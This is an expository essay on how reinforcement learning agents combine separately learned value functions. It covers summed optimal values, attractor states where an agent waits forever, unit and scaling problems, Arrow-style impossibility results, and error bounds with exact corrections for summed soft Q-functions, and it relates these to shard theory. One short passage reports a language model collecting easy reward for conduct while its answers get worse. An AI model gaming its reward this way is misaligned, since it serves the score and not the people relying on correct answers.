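# Combining separately learned value functions into one policy, and whether this models an agent with several values

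## Several learned values in one agent

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with agents, which are programs that choose actions one after another and learn from a numerical reward. In the standard setting there is one reward, and the agent learns a value function that estimates how much of it to expect in the future. An agent can also learn several value functions, one per goal, but it can take only one action at a time. If it has learned to value several things, can we write down how those values jointly determine what it does?

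Combining separately learned value functions can reduce the training a robot needs. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to stack Lego blocks and pointed out that the number of ways to combine goals grows exponentially with the number of goals. Ten goals allow 1,023 selections, and training a physical robot from scratch for each would be impractical. In their example, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere breaks down into reaching the right x-coordinate, reaching the right y-coordinate and avoiding obstacles. A robot could learn these skills one at a time and combine them afterwards without further training.

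The question also matters for describing existing agents, including humans. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, holds that a person's values are influences on decisions, called shards. Past reinforcement forms these influences, and particular contexts activate them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, uses friendship as its example. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led to the moment, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke, grow stronger. From then on, a "friendship-shard" pushes towards spending time together whenever the friend is nearby. Several shards can be active at once, and the theory describes them as bidding for plans, with the person's behaviour as the outcome.

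Shard theory does not specify how large a shard's bid is or how several bids combine into one decision, and its sympathisers have complained about this too. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, whose author finds the theory promising, objects that there is "no way of attaching numbers to its concepts", which makes any particular shard explanation hard to refute. The post sketches an agent with one shard for doughnuts and one for staying thin, and gives each more bidding power in some rooms than in others. It leaves open whether those powers should add or multiply when two contexts hold at once. In a comment on the post, a sceptical reader asked what facts about reinforcement learners, if any, the theory predicts. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* likewise finds too few concrete, formal predictions for it to count as a theory of how such learners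 form values, and Turner has agreed in debate with critics that it needs more precision.

Reinforcement learning already has exact, quantitative rules for combining several learned value functions, some of them with proofs. Engineers developed these rules for robots and simulated agents, not to model shards, so whether they describe shards is an open question.

### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which the agent's policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before choosing again. If the agent can observe the full state of the environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

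Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, specify such a process by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of the return:

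$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts for 0.81. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent with γ = 0 as myopic, because it considers only the next reward, and an agent with γ near 1 as farsighted. The same formula covers tasks that end if we treat the ending as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

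The market example is a small invented problem that is easy to solve by hand, but several of the combination rules get it wrong. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts at S and goes either to a market, M, or to a house, H. It can collect two kinds of reward, one for apples and one for books.

| State | Action | Apples | Books | Combined reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go to the market | 0 | 0 | 0 | M |
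| S | go to the house | 0 | 0 | 0 | H |
| M | take apples | 1 | 0 | 1 | end |
| M | take books | 0 | 1 | 1 | end |
| M | wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | M again |
| H | take apples | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | end |
| H | take books | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | end |
| H | eat dinner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | end |

The combined reward is a weighted sum of the component rewards, here with a weight of 1 on each. Other weights would describe an agent with different preferences, or the same agent at another time. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values water more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry. The combined reward measures how well a policy serves both goals. Using this measure is already a substantive choice, because an agent made of shards need not have any single reward that its behaviour maximises.

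Dinner could be called a compromise action. It has the highest total in the table, but an agent that cared only about apples or only about books would never choose it.

### The value of a plan and the best attainable value

A policy assigns to each state a probability for each available action. Once a policy π is fixed, every action has a definite worth. The action value, or Q-function, is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following π:

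$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid s, a, \text{ then } \pi\right]$$

The optimal action value is the expected return when the agent takes the action and afterwards follows the best policy for the reward in question. *Value of an Optimal Policy*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, writes it recursively, as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best choice in the next state:

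$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

An agent that knows these numbers needs no further planning. It takes the action with the highest value in the current state, which is called the greedy choice.

The market example can be solved for the combined reward by working backwards. At the house, the best option is dinner, worth 1.2. At the market, apples and books are worth 1 each, and waiting is worth 0.9 because the agent can then collect at most 1, a step late. From the start, S, going to the house is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and going to the market is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting once at the market before taking something lowers the return from S to 0.81, and waiting forever lowers it to 0. Randomising between plans averages their returns, so it can't beat the best single plan. That plan is to go to the house and choose dinner,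 which returns a fifth more than the best market plan.

An agent can also get there from a poor policy by repeatedly evaluating and improving it. As Barreto and colleagues recall, a policy that is greedy with respect to the action values of an old policy is never worse than the old one. Suppose an agent goes to the market and would take apples wherever it was. The house is correctly valued at only 0.63 under that policy, because the agent would take the apples there, which are worth 0.7. The first round of improvement therefore keeps the trip to the market and changes only what the agent would choose at the house, from apples to dinner. Under this new policy the house is worth 1.08, so the second round sends the agent there.

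The two kinds of value differ even more for a single component. For apples alone, the optimal action value of going to the market is 0.9, which is right only if the agent takes apples once it arrives. With the same rewards and layout, the apple value of the trip is zero if the agent's policy is to take books, and 0.45 if it tosses a fair coin between the two.

For one fixed policy, the values for separate rewards add up exactly to the value for the combined reward. An agent that goes to the house and eats dinner collects a discounted 0.54 in apples and 0.54 in books, so the policy's value for the combined reward is 1.08. Both component values are expectations over the same distribution of futures, so adding them gives the same result as adding the rewards first. The same holds for weighted sums.

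Optimal values have no such guarantee, because each may depend on a different future. The trip to the market has an optimal value of 0.9 for apples and 0.9 for books, but these depend on leaving with apples and leaving with books, respectively, and no single visit yields both. The market also scores higher than the house on each component alone, 0.9 to 0.63, although the house is the better destination for the two together.

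### Rewarding randomness

A greedy agent always takes the highest-valued action, even when another is nearly as good. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) uses a different objective, which also rewards the agent for spreading probability across actions. In every state it visits, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus the entropy of its policy there multiplied by a temperature, α. Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. It is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and highest if all actions are equally likely.

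The action value for this objective is the soft Q-function. It counts the reward for the present action, then all later rewards and entropy bonuses. The matching value of a state replaces the ordinary maximum with a smoothed one. For a finite set of actions it is

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

and the optimal policy chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

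so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/α). As the temperature approaches zero, the smoothed maximum turns into the ordinary one, and the agent simply takes the best action.

At the house, every action ends the episode, so the soft Q-values for the combined reward are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.2. The agent eats dinner only 45 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1. At temperature 1, the smoothed value of the house is 1.99, of which only 0.93 is expected reward and the rest is an entropy bonus for acting unpredictably.

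Such an agent also steers towards states in which it will be able to act randomly later, which, as Haarnoja, Tang and their co-authors stress, makes it different from a greedy agent with noise added. The market example is a rather extreme case. Waiting at the market earns no reward but allows another round of random choice, and at temperature 1 this makes the market worth 3.03 and the house 1.99. The agent now favours the market and, once there, waits about 74 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.1 the house is again worth more, at 1.20 against 1.11 for the market. A proof that some soft policy is close to optimal therefore applies to reward and randomness together, and at a high temperature the policy may do poorly on reward alone.

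Soft values, too, come in a fixed-policy and an optimal version. *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR* (2025) defines the soft Q-function for an arbitrary policy, using that policy's own expected future rewards and entropy. If two components evaluate the same policy, summing their soft values counts the entropy bonus twice. Averaging both the rewards and the Q-functions, as the 2018 robot study did, counts it once.

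### Three ways to combine

The most direct method is to add the component values for each action and choose by the total, which is how Haarnoja and colleagues combined their robot's skills. Barreto and colleagues introduced generalized policy improvement, in which the agent evaluates each policy it already knows on the current combined reward and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. A logical approach treats goals as statements and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It builds the value function for a compound goal, such as reaching a place that is blue and not square, from the value functions for its parts.

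## What goes wrong when separately optimal values are added

An agent that adds its components' optimal values takes the action with the highest weighted total:

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{*}(s,a)$$

Because the optimal values may depend on different futures, these summed values can exceed anything a real policy could earn.

### The total is never too low

Assume that no weight is negative, and let π* be the best policy for the combined reward. Because π* is a single fixed policy, its component values add up exactly to its value for the combined reward, which *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) derives from the linearity of expectation. For any one component, following π* can't earn more than following the policy that is best for that component alone. Together these two facts give

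$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi^*}(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{*}(s,a) = Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)$$

so the summed values are never below the true optimal value for the combined reward.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) derive the same inequality in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* from the recursive form of the optimal value. Each component's value includes the value of that component's own best next action, so summing the values amounts to choosing a next action separately for each component, although the agent can take only one. The sum is always at least as large as the value of the best joint choice, and it is too large in states where the components disagree about the best next action.

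Subtracting the true value from the total gives the optimism error exactly:

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) - Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\left[Q_i^{*}(s,a) - Q_i^{\pi^*}(s,a)\right]$$

This error is the weighted sum of what each component loses when the agent serves all of them together. (For soft values, Haarnoja and colleagues bound the corresponding gap.) An error of the same size for every action would be harmless because it would not change their ranking. In the market example, the error is 0.9 for going to the market and 0.18 for going to the house, so it favours the market, the worse destination.

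The inequality can fail when a weight is negative. Suppose an agent likes apples and dislikes books, with weights of 1 and −1. Waiting at the market has a total of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but its true optimal value is 0.9, because the agent can take the apples next and leave the books alone. The value function for books measures how well the agent can collect them, not how well it can avoid them. If the agent learns a separate value function for avoiding books, the inequality holds again.

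The error is zero when a single policy is best for every positively weighted component from the next step onwards. This always holds for a last-step decision, because no decisions follow it, which is why the totals at the house are all correct. It can also hold at earlier steps, as it would if the only stall at the market sold apples and books in one bag. A component that earns the same whatever the agent does adds no error, because every policy is best for it.

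Many ordinary tasks fall outside these cases. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) points out that the optimal action values for reaching the nearer of two places are not a linear combination of the values for reaching each place.

### An agent that waits for ever

The totals for the whole market example, with a weight of 1 on each component, are as follows.

| State | Action | Apple value | Book value | Total | True optimal value |
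|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go to the market | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| S | go to the house | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| M | take apples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | take books | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M | wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| H | take apples | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| H | take books | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| H | eat dinner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The agent first goes to the market, where waiting has the highest total, so it waits. This leaves it in the same state with the same totals, so it waits again. It never takes anything and earns 0. An agent with only the apple values would have taken the apples as soon as it reached the market, for a reward of 1 there, and an agent with only the book values would have done the same with the books.

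A general condition for this follows quickly. Suppose that staying in a state *s* earns nothing. Each component's value for staying is then its best value in *s*, discounted by one step. The agent therefore prefers to stay whenever

$$\gamma \sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i^{*}(s,a) \;>\; \max_{a \neq \text{stay}} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{*}(s,a)$$

Laroche and colleagues call a state that meets this condition an attractor. At the market the left side is 2γ and the right side is 1, so any discount factor above 0.5 traps the agent. Most reinforcement learning uses discount factors well above that. If the two rewards are unequal, the agent waits only if the discount factor exceeds the larger reward's share of their sum, which is 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1.

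Laroche and colleagues discuss the resemblance to the story of Buridan's ass, which dies because it is exactly as hungry as it is thirsty. A coin toss would settle the ass's tie, but the market agent's total is higher for waiting than for taking either good. Even if the apples were worth 1.1, the total for taking them would be 1.1 and the total for waiting would be 1.89. Some random behaviour eventually gets the agent out. If it picks uniformly among its three actions a tenth of the time, its expected return at the market is about 0.42, compared with 1 for taking something immediately.

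An attractor can also arise when the goals are compatible. In an example from the same work, an agent stands with a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. It could collect all three in turn. But moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two, while bumping into the wall leaves it two steps from all three. At a discount factor of 0.9, the values add up to 2.43 for walking into the wall and about 2.36 for moving towards any of the fruits, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. The same happens at any discount factor between 0.5 and 1.

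Instead of standing still, the agent may wander among similar states with the same prospects, without ever completing a goal. In other cases, the agent leaves the attractor only because the map gives it no way to stay.

### How common are attractors?

Laroche and colleagues found such a failure in a small video game. The character, Pac-Boy, moved through an 11-by-11 maze, earning 1 for each fruit and losing 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. Each possible fruit location and each ghost had its own learning component, so about 40 were active at the start of a typical game. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent walked to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near, which it then avoided perfectly. It scored barely better than a simple baseline that learned a single value function for the whole game.

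Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the same agent nearly optimal. Going for the closest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so the agent lost little by ignoring distant rewards. The fix is less useful elsewhere, because at a discount factor of 0.4 a reward on the tenth step counts for less than 0.0003 of its full value, compared with 0.39 at 0.9. With random noise added to the rewards, the short-sighted agent could no longer detect distant fruit.

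They also proved that two conditions rule attractors out. One is that no action ever sets any component back by more than one turn. Some scheduling problems satisfy it, because working on one task only delays the others. The market doesn't, because taking the apples ends the episode and the entire value of the books is lost.

The other condition applies to deterministic problems in which rewards are never negative and the agent can undo every move. With *n* actions, a discount factor γ of at most 1/(*n* − 1) guarantees that some action is worth at least as much as staying put. Suppose the components are grouped by the action each ranks highest, *A* is the highest total value of any group, and *B* is the total for all the other groups. Taking the top group's action delays the other components by at most two steps, one for the move and one for undoing it, so it is worth at least *A* + γ²*B*.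 Staying is worth γ(*A* + *B*). Acting is therefore at least as good if *A* ≥ γ*B*, which holds because *B* is at most (*n* − 1)*A* and γ is at most 1/(*n* − 1).

With four directions of movement, this gives a safe discount factor of one third. Few designers would accept such a short horizon. Each condition guarantees only that the agent won't prefer standing still, not that it will behave optimally.

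Adding optimal values still has a practical advantage. In a separate test on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits, the same researchers trained neural networks on 1,000 example states. The networks learned the summed values more easily than the true optimal return, even though acting on the exact sums would have led to worse behaviour. Performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1. Someone with little training data might reasonably choose the summed values if the task has a short horizon.

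### Good and bad compromises

Eating dinner at the house and waiting at the market are both compromise actions in the table. Each is second best for apples and for books, and each has the highest total in its state. But waiting is a very bad choice, even though dinner is the best thing the agent can do.

When the agent eats dinner, it receives 0.6 in apples and 0.6 in books from the same meal, so it obtains the full 1.2. The total of 1.8 for waiting adds rewards from two futures that cannot both happen, and no plan that begins with waiting earns more than 0.9.

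The component values alone can't distinguish the two cases, because they don't record which later actions they depend on. One way to check is to pick a single policy, evaluate it for every component and add those values. The sum is still 1.2 for dinner but drops to at most 0.9 for waiting. Russell and Zimdars proposed in 2003 that each component should learn the value of the agent's actual policy. This builds the check into training, but the components then have to learn together.

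Banning all compromises would be a mistake, because an agent that always followed one component or the other would avoid waiting at the market but would also never eat dinner.

A compromise can also lose something that neither component measures. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives an example with three possible destinations and no way back from any of them. One reward function counts only a first feature of the destination, and the other counts only a second. Maximising either function alone leads to a destination that also has a third feature, which neither function counts. Maximising their sum leads to the remaining destination, which lacks that feature. The arithmetic is correct, and the agent gets the highest combined reward. But if its designers cared about the third feature, the agent misses something that it would have delivered by accident had it maximised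 either function alone.

### When opposed values cancel

An agent at a junction might have two value components. Turning left is worth 5 to one and −5 to the other, and turning right is worth the reverse. Standing still is worth 0.1 to each. The totals are 0 for each turn and 0.2 for standing still, so the agent stands still. Adding the values cancels the two strong preferences and selects an action that is worth little to either component.

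If these are the rewards for a last-step decision, standing still is best for the combined reward. Anyone who objects is rejecting the combined reward as a standard, perhaps because they would rather let the components take turns. The case is different if the values depend on later actions, as they do for the agent with three fruits. Compared with bumping into the wall, a step north raises the value for the northern fruit by 0.09 and lowers the value for each of the other two by 0.081. Together the losses outweigh the gain. But the agent could go back for the other fruits afterwards, and the loss is mostly an artefact of valuing each fruit as if it were the only one.

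Cancellation does not always ruin the behaviour. *Will it Blend?* (2018) combined the learned values for collecting blue objects and for collecting squares, and the agent came close to the best policy for collecting a blue square. But the paper warns that a combined value function can have local optima, where an agent may settle before reaching its target because everything nearby looks worse.

### Values without a common unit

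Multiplying every reward in a component by ten multiplies its optimal values by ten and leaves its own best policy unchanged, so we can't learn a component's scale by watching how it behaves alone. But when components are added, their scales can strongly affect which action has the highest total value.

Multiplying the apple values by ten gives totals at the house of 7 for apples, 0.7 for books and 6.6 for dinner, so the agent now takes the apples and leaves the dinner. This problem is separate from optimism, because these totals are exact. Taking the apples is the right choice for an agent that values apples ten times as much. It is a mistake only if the factor of ten came from an arbitrary choice of units.

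The same change happens to stop the agent from waiting at the market. Taking apples now scores 10 and waiting scores 9.9, so the agent takes the apples. With a factor of five, it would still have waited, because waiting would have scored 5.4 and taking apples 5. One component has to dominate the other almost completely before the attractor disappears, and the agent then earns 0.9 from the start, less than the 1.08 it could have earned at the house.

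Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested how mismatched scales affect a learning agent. Their agent was a rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf on a 5-by-5 grid. One component received a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for every step without food. The other received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step that avoided it. A separate score measured the rabbit's overall performance, giving 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

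Multiplying the wolf component's rewards by ten made the agent that added its components' values settle at a lower score. The components had learned the value of the agent's actual behaviour, so the change in scale alone caused the drop, without the components overestimating future rewards.

Their remedy, called Arbi-Q, adds an arbitrator, a learner that chooses which component picks the action in each state. The arbitrator has its own reward and never compares the components' values. In the rabbit's world, it learned to follow the wolf component when the wolf was close and the food component otherwise. It scored about as well as the summed agent did with matching scales, and multiplying the wolf rewards by ten made no difference.

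The comparison isn't quite even, because the arbitrator trained directly on the evaluation score and the summed agent did not. The method also requires somebody to write a reward for the agent's overall good, and the arbitrator has to learn from experience with the combined task, so the designer can't simply put old components together and run them. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge another limit, that the agent can only take actions that some component recommends. In the market example, such an agent would go to the market, because both components recommend it, and collect 0.9. If we placed it at the house, it would take apples or books for 0.7 and pass up a dinner worth 1.2.

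Goals can get out of balance even when someone has chosen the weights deliberately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers and for good conduct, such as avoiding redundant steps. The sum led to better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone. But points for conduct are often easier to earn, and a model can collect them while its answers get worse, because a high total doesn't require a correct answer. This isn't an optimism error, since the designers added the rewards before training.

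### Is there an ideal arbitrator?

Adding values is very sensitive to their units. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) argued in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* that no rule for combining values can have every property we would like. They started from the view that the components of a realistic agent have different and sometimes conflicting goals, and that existing methods tacitly assumed the components' preferences were comparable.

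Their argument uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states it for rules that turn individual preferences into collective preferences. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and the collective preferences are transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Suppose also that the group prefers A to B whenever everybody does, and that its ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. Then one individual is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

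In the version for learning agents, as Simpkins and Isbell summarise it, the components are the voters and the actions are the candidates. An ideal arbitrator would

- work with any set of components;
- take an action that every component prefers;
- compare two actions without regard to a third;
- make the same choice if someone rescales one component's values;
- prevent any component from always getting its way.

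With three or more actions, no arbitrator does all of this.

The impossibility result depends mostly on the condition about rescaling. Arrow's original theorem is about rankings, but action values also have sizes, and a rule that uses those sizes can escape the theorem. Adding the values satisfies the other four conditions and fails this one. An arbitrator can therefore still work if something outside the components sets an exchange rate between their values. Shard theory would also need such an exchange rate if shards' bids are to be added.

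For the impossibility result to hold, "rescaling" has to include adding a constant as well as multiplying by a positive number. Suppose all values are positive and the arbitrator multiplies the component values for each action instead of adding them. Making one component ten times larger then makes every product ten times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged, so this rule avoids dictatorship and ignores units, but added constants can still change the ranking. In a task that never ends, adding a fixed bonus to a component's reward on every step raises all its values equally and leaves its best policy unchanged, so the zero point can be as arbitrary as the unit. At the house, adding 10 to all the apple values changes the winner under multiplication from dinner to books, by 7 to 6.36, while dinner still wins under addition. Multiplying doesn't help with optimism either, since waiting at the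 market scores 0.81 and the other actions score 0.

Bhat and colleagues responded by recommending that designers state the trade-offs between goals explicitly, and proposed treating arbitration as a scheduling problem. According to Simpkins and Isbell, Bhat and colleagues wanted a "benevolent dictator", a special module that would make the choice, but left open how it would work. Arbi-Q is one way such a module could work.

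The market example casts doubt on the condition that the arbitrator should take an action every component prefers. At S, both components prefer the market, so an arbitrator that follows this condition goes there and misses the better combined reward at the house. Changing the weights on the component values can't help, because neither component's value for the house includes the dinner, and 0.9*w* + 0.9*v* is greater than 0.63*w* + 0.63*v* for any positive weights *w* and *v*.

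## Error bounds for summed soft Q-functions

A component's optimal value is a poor guide for a combined agent because it is calculated as if the agent will later pursue only that component's goal. Entropy bonuses weaken this assumption. An agent rewarded for randomness sometimes takes actions that do little for its goal, even if it has only one, so its soft Q-function already allows for some departures from the plan that best serves that goal.

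Suppose an agent at temperature 1 has one last choice, between going left and going right. Going left is worth *x* to the first component and 0 to the second, and going right is worth 0 to the first and *x* to the second. If *x* is 1, each component's own policy would choose its higher-valued action 73 per cent of the time. The two policies overlap a good deal, so adding the components' values should cause little error. If *x* is 4, each policy would choose its higher-valued action 98 per cent of the time, and the two would hardly overlap.

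Haarnoja and colleagues turned this intuition into a guarantee. They average two component rewards and, to match, two optimal soft Q-functions:

$$r_C = \tfrac12 (r_1 + r_2), \qquad Q_{\Sigma} = \tfrac12 (Q_1^{*} + Q_2^{*})$$

The combined policy, π_Σ, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*_Σ). The agent has not learned *Q*\*_C, the optimal soft Q-function for the averaged reward. The guarantee limits how far *Q*_Σ can exceed *Q*\*_C, and then how much the agent loses by acting on *Q*_Σ. The published proof covers two components at temperature 1, and its authors call the extension to more components and other temperatures straightforward.

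### The lemma and the theorem

The guarantee measures disagreement between the component policies by the Rényi divergence of order 1/2. In a state *s* with finitely many actions, this is

$$\delta(s) = -2 \log \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a|s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}$$

For a robot with continuous movements, an integral replaces the sum. The sum equals 1 if the policies are identical and 0 if they have no action in common, so the divergence ranges from 0 to infinity. In the left-or-right choice, the divergence is 0.24 for *x* = 1 and 2.65 for *x* = 4.

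The divergence compares the policies in a single state, but a soft Q-function looks ahead over many. The lemma therefore accumulates the divergence over the future:

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_C^{*}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) - C(s,a)$$

$$C(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\delta(s') + \max_{a'} C(s',a')\right]$$

The first inequality is the soft version of the rule that summed optimal values are never too low. The recursion for *C* has the same form as the one for an ordinary optimal value, with the divergence in place of the reward. *C* is therefore the total divergence an adversary could collect by steering the agent into the states where its components disagree most. The bound includes the divergence in those states even though the real agent may never visit them.

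An agent can overestimate its prospects and still act well, so the theorem deals with the value that the combined policy really achieves:

$$Q_C^{\pi_{\Sigma}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_C^{*}(s,a) - D(s,a)$$

$$D(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\Sigma}}\left[C(s',a') + D(s',a')\right]$$

*D* adds up the values of *C* that the agent encounters as it follows its own combined policy. Each *C* is already a total over a worst possible future, so *D* can count the same disagreement many times. Haarnoja and colleagues thought the bound was probably quite loose. They valued it mainly for showing that the bound on the loss shrinks as the component policies become more alike.

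### Where the divergence comes from

The proof rests on one identity. Substituting the two optimal soft policies, each exp(*Q* − *V*) at temperature 1, into the divergence and rearranging gives

$$\log \sum_a \exp Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) = \tfrac12\left(V_1(s) + V_2(s)\right) - \tfrac12\,\delta(s)$$

The left side is the soft value of a state for an agent that acts on the averaged Q-function. The right side is the average of the two components' state values minus half the divergence. *Q*_Σ uses the average without subtracting this term, so it overestimates the value of the next state by half the divergence there.

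Earlier values depend on later ones, so correcting this for one step isn't enough. The proof starts from *Q*_Σ and repeatedly recomputes every action's value from the values of the states that follow, which converges to *Q*\*_C. In each round, the proof replaces the correction still to come from later states with its largest value over all actions, which produces the maximum in the recursion for *C*.

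The printed lemma uses the full divergence, although the derivation gives only half of it. The lemma is still true because the divergence is never negative, but its error bound is twice as large as the one in the proof.

The left-or-right choice shows the difference. If the choice comes one step from now and the discount factor is 0.9, each component values reaching it at 0.9 log(1 + e^x). For the averaged reward, both actions are worth *x*/2, so the true value is 0.9(log 2 + *x*/2). The error of the average is therefore

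$$-0.9 \log \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)} = 0.9 \log \cosh(x/2)$$

For *x* = 1, the averaged value is 1.18 and the true value is 1.07, an error of about 0.11. For *x* = 4, the values are 3.62 and 2.42, an error of 1.19. The version of the bound in the proof gives exactly these errors, because no decisions follow the choice and so the bound doesn't need to allow for a worse future. The printed version gives 0.22 and 2.39.

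The combined policy is optimal for the averaged reward at the choice itself. Both actions have the same average value, so the agent picks each with equal probability, and *D* is correctly zero. The inflated value does harm only if the agent could have gone somewhere else a step earlier.

Low temperatures are less of a problem than Haarnoja and colleagues suggest. They also remark that two different deterministic policies have infinite divergence, and conclude that such policies are poorly suited to being combined. The correction in the proof, though, is half the divergence times the temperature α. The divergence grows as α falls, but with a finite set of actions the product stays finite. With *x* = 1, the error is 0.11 at temperature 1, 0.39 at temperature 0.1 and 0.45 in the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

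### The bound at the market

Averaging halves the combined rewards in the market example, so taking apples at the market earns 0.5. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.05 give the same problems as temperatures of 1 and 0.1 did for the summed rewards. The table shows the results for the action of waiting at the market. *C* and *D* use the smaller factor from the proof.

| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.05 |
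|---|---|---|
| Averaged value of waiting | 1.52 | 0.906 |
| True optimal soft value of waiting | 1.37 | 0.499 |
| Error of the average | 0.15 | 0.407 |
| Largest error allowed by *C* | 0.48 | 0.906 |
| Chance of waiting, best soft policy | 74% | 33% |
| Chance of waiting, combined policy | 79% | 99.9% |
| Loss from the combined policy | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| Largest loss allowed by *D* | 1.19 | 8.1 |

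At the higher temperature, the combined policy achieves 99 per cent of the best soft value at the market. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the best soft policy also spends most of its time waiting, for the entropy bonus. At the lower temperature, where reward matters more, the attractor returns. The combined policy hardly ever takes anything and achieves about 1 per cent of the best soft value.

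Even at the best temperature, a combined agent at the market earns only about three quarters of the reward it would get by taking something immediately. More randomness makes the components' expectations more compatible, but it also reduces the reward's influence on the agent's choices.

The bounds hold throughout, but they are nearly uninformative at the lower temperature. The lemma places the value of waiting between roughly 0 and 0.906, and the theorem allows a loss of 8.1 in a problem where no policy can collect a reward above 0.6. Both bounds are loose because, in the worst case, the agent waits forever and meets the same disagreement at every step.

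### An exact correction

Haarnoja and colleagues ended by asking whether someone could derive a correction that removes the bias from the combined Q-function. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, supplied one. For a reward that gives weight *b* to the first component and 1 − *b* to the second, they define

$$C_b(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log \sum_{a'} \pi_1(a'|s')^{b}\, \pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b} \exp\left(-C_b(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

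and prove that

$$Q_b^{*}(s,a) = b\,Q_1^{*}(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2^{*}(s,a) - C_b(s,a)$$

This is an equality. The proof uses the same iteration as before, starting from the weighted average, but keeps a separate correction for each later action instead of replacing the remaining correction with its maximum. The exponential gives little weight to actions that lead to further conflict, because an agent with correct values would tend to avoid them. The iteration converges to the true optimal soft Q-function, so the total subtracted is exactly the error in the weighted average.

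At the market, with a temperature of 0.05, the correction lowers the value of waiting by 0.407, whereas the lemma would lower it by 0.906. The correction also fixes the decision at the start. The averaged value is higher for going to the market (0.906) than for going to the house (0.636), but the corrected value is higher for the house (0.541) than for the market (0.499).

The agent can learn the correction from experience gathered while learning the components. It doesn't need to observe both rewards at once or practice the combined task. But the correction depends on the weights, so Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network that takes *b* as an input, and sampled a new value of *b* at every update. They did this for each pair of policies, and ten components would make 45 pairs.

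Hunt and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of policies, but with more than two, the correction depends on the whole list of weights and on the overlap of all the policies together. In general, the agent can't obtain this correction by adding up the corrections for pairs of policies. Hunt and colleagues warn that it becomes much harder to estimate, and suggest generalized policy improvement for large collections of policies.

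They also tried learning the correction only for equal weights and multiplying it by 4*b*(1 − *b*) for other weights. This shortcut is exact if both policies are normal distributions with the same spread and the correction doesn't depend on the action. They say these assumptions are unjustified. In the left-or-right choice with weights of a quarter and three quarters, the shortcut is almost exact for *x* = 1, but for *x* = 4 it subtracts 0.89 instead of 0.80. It worked nearly as well as the full correction in most of their simulated control tasks.

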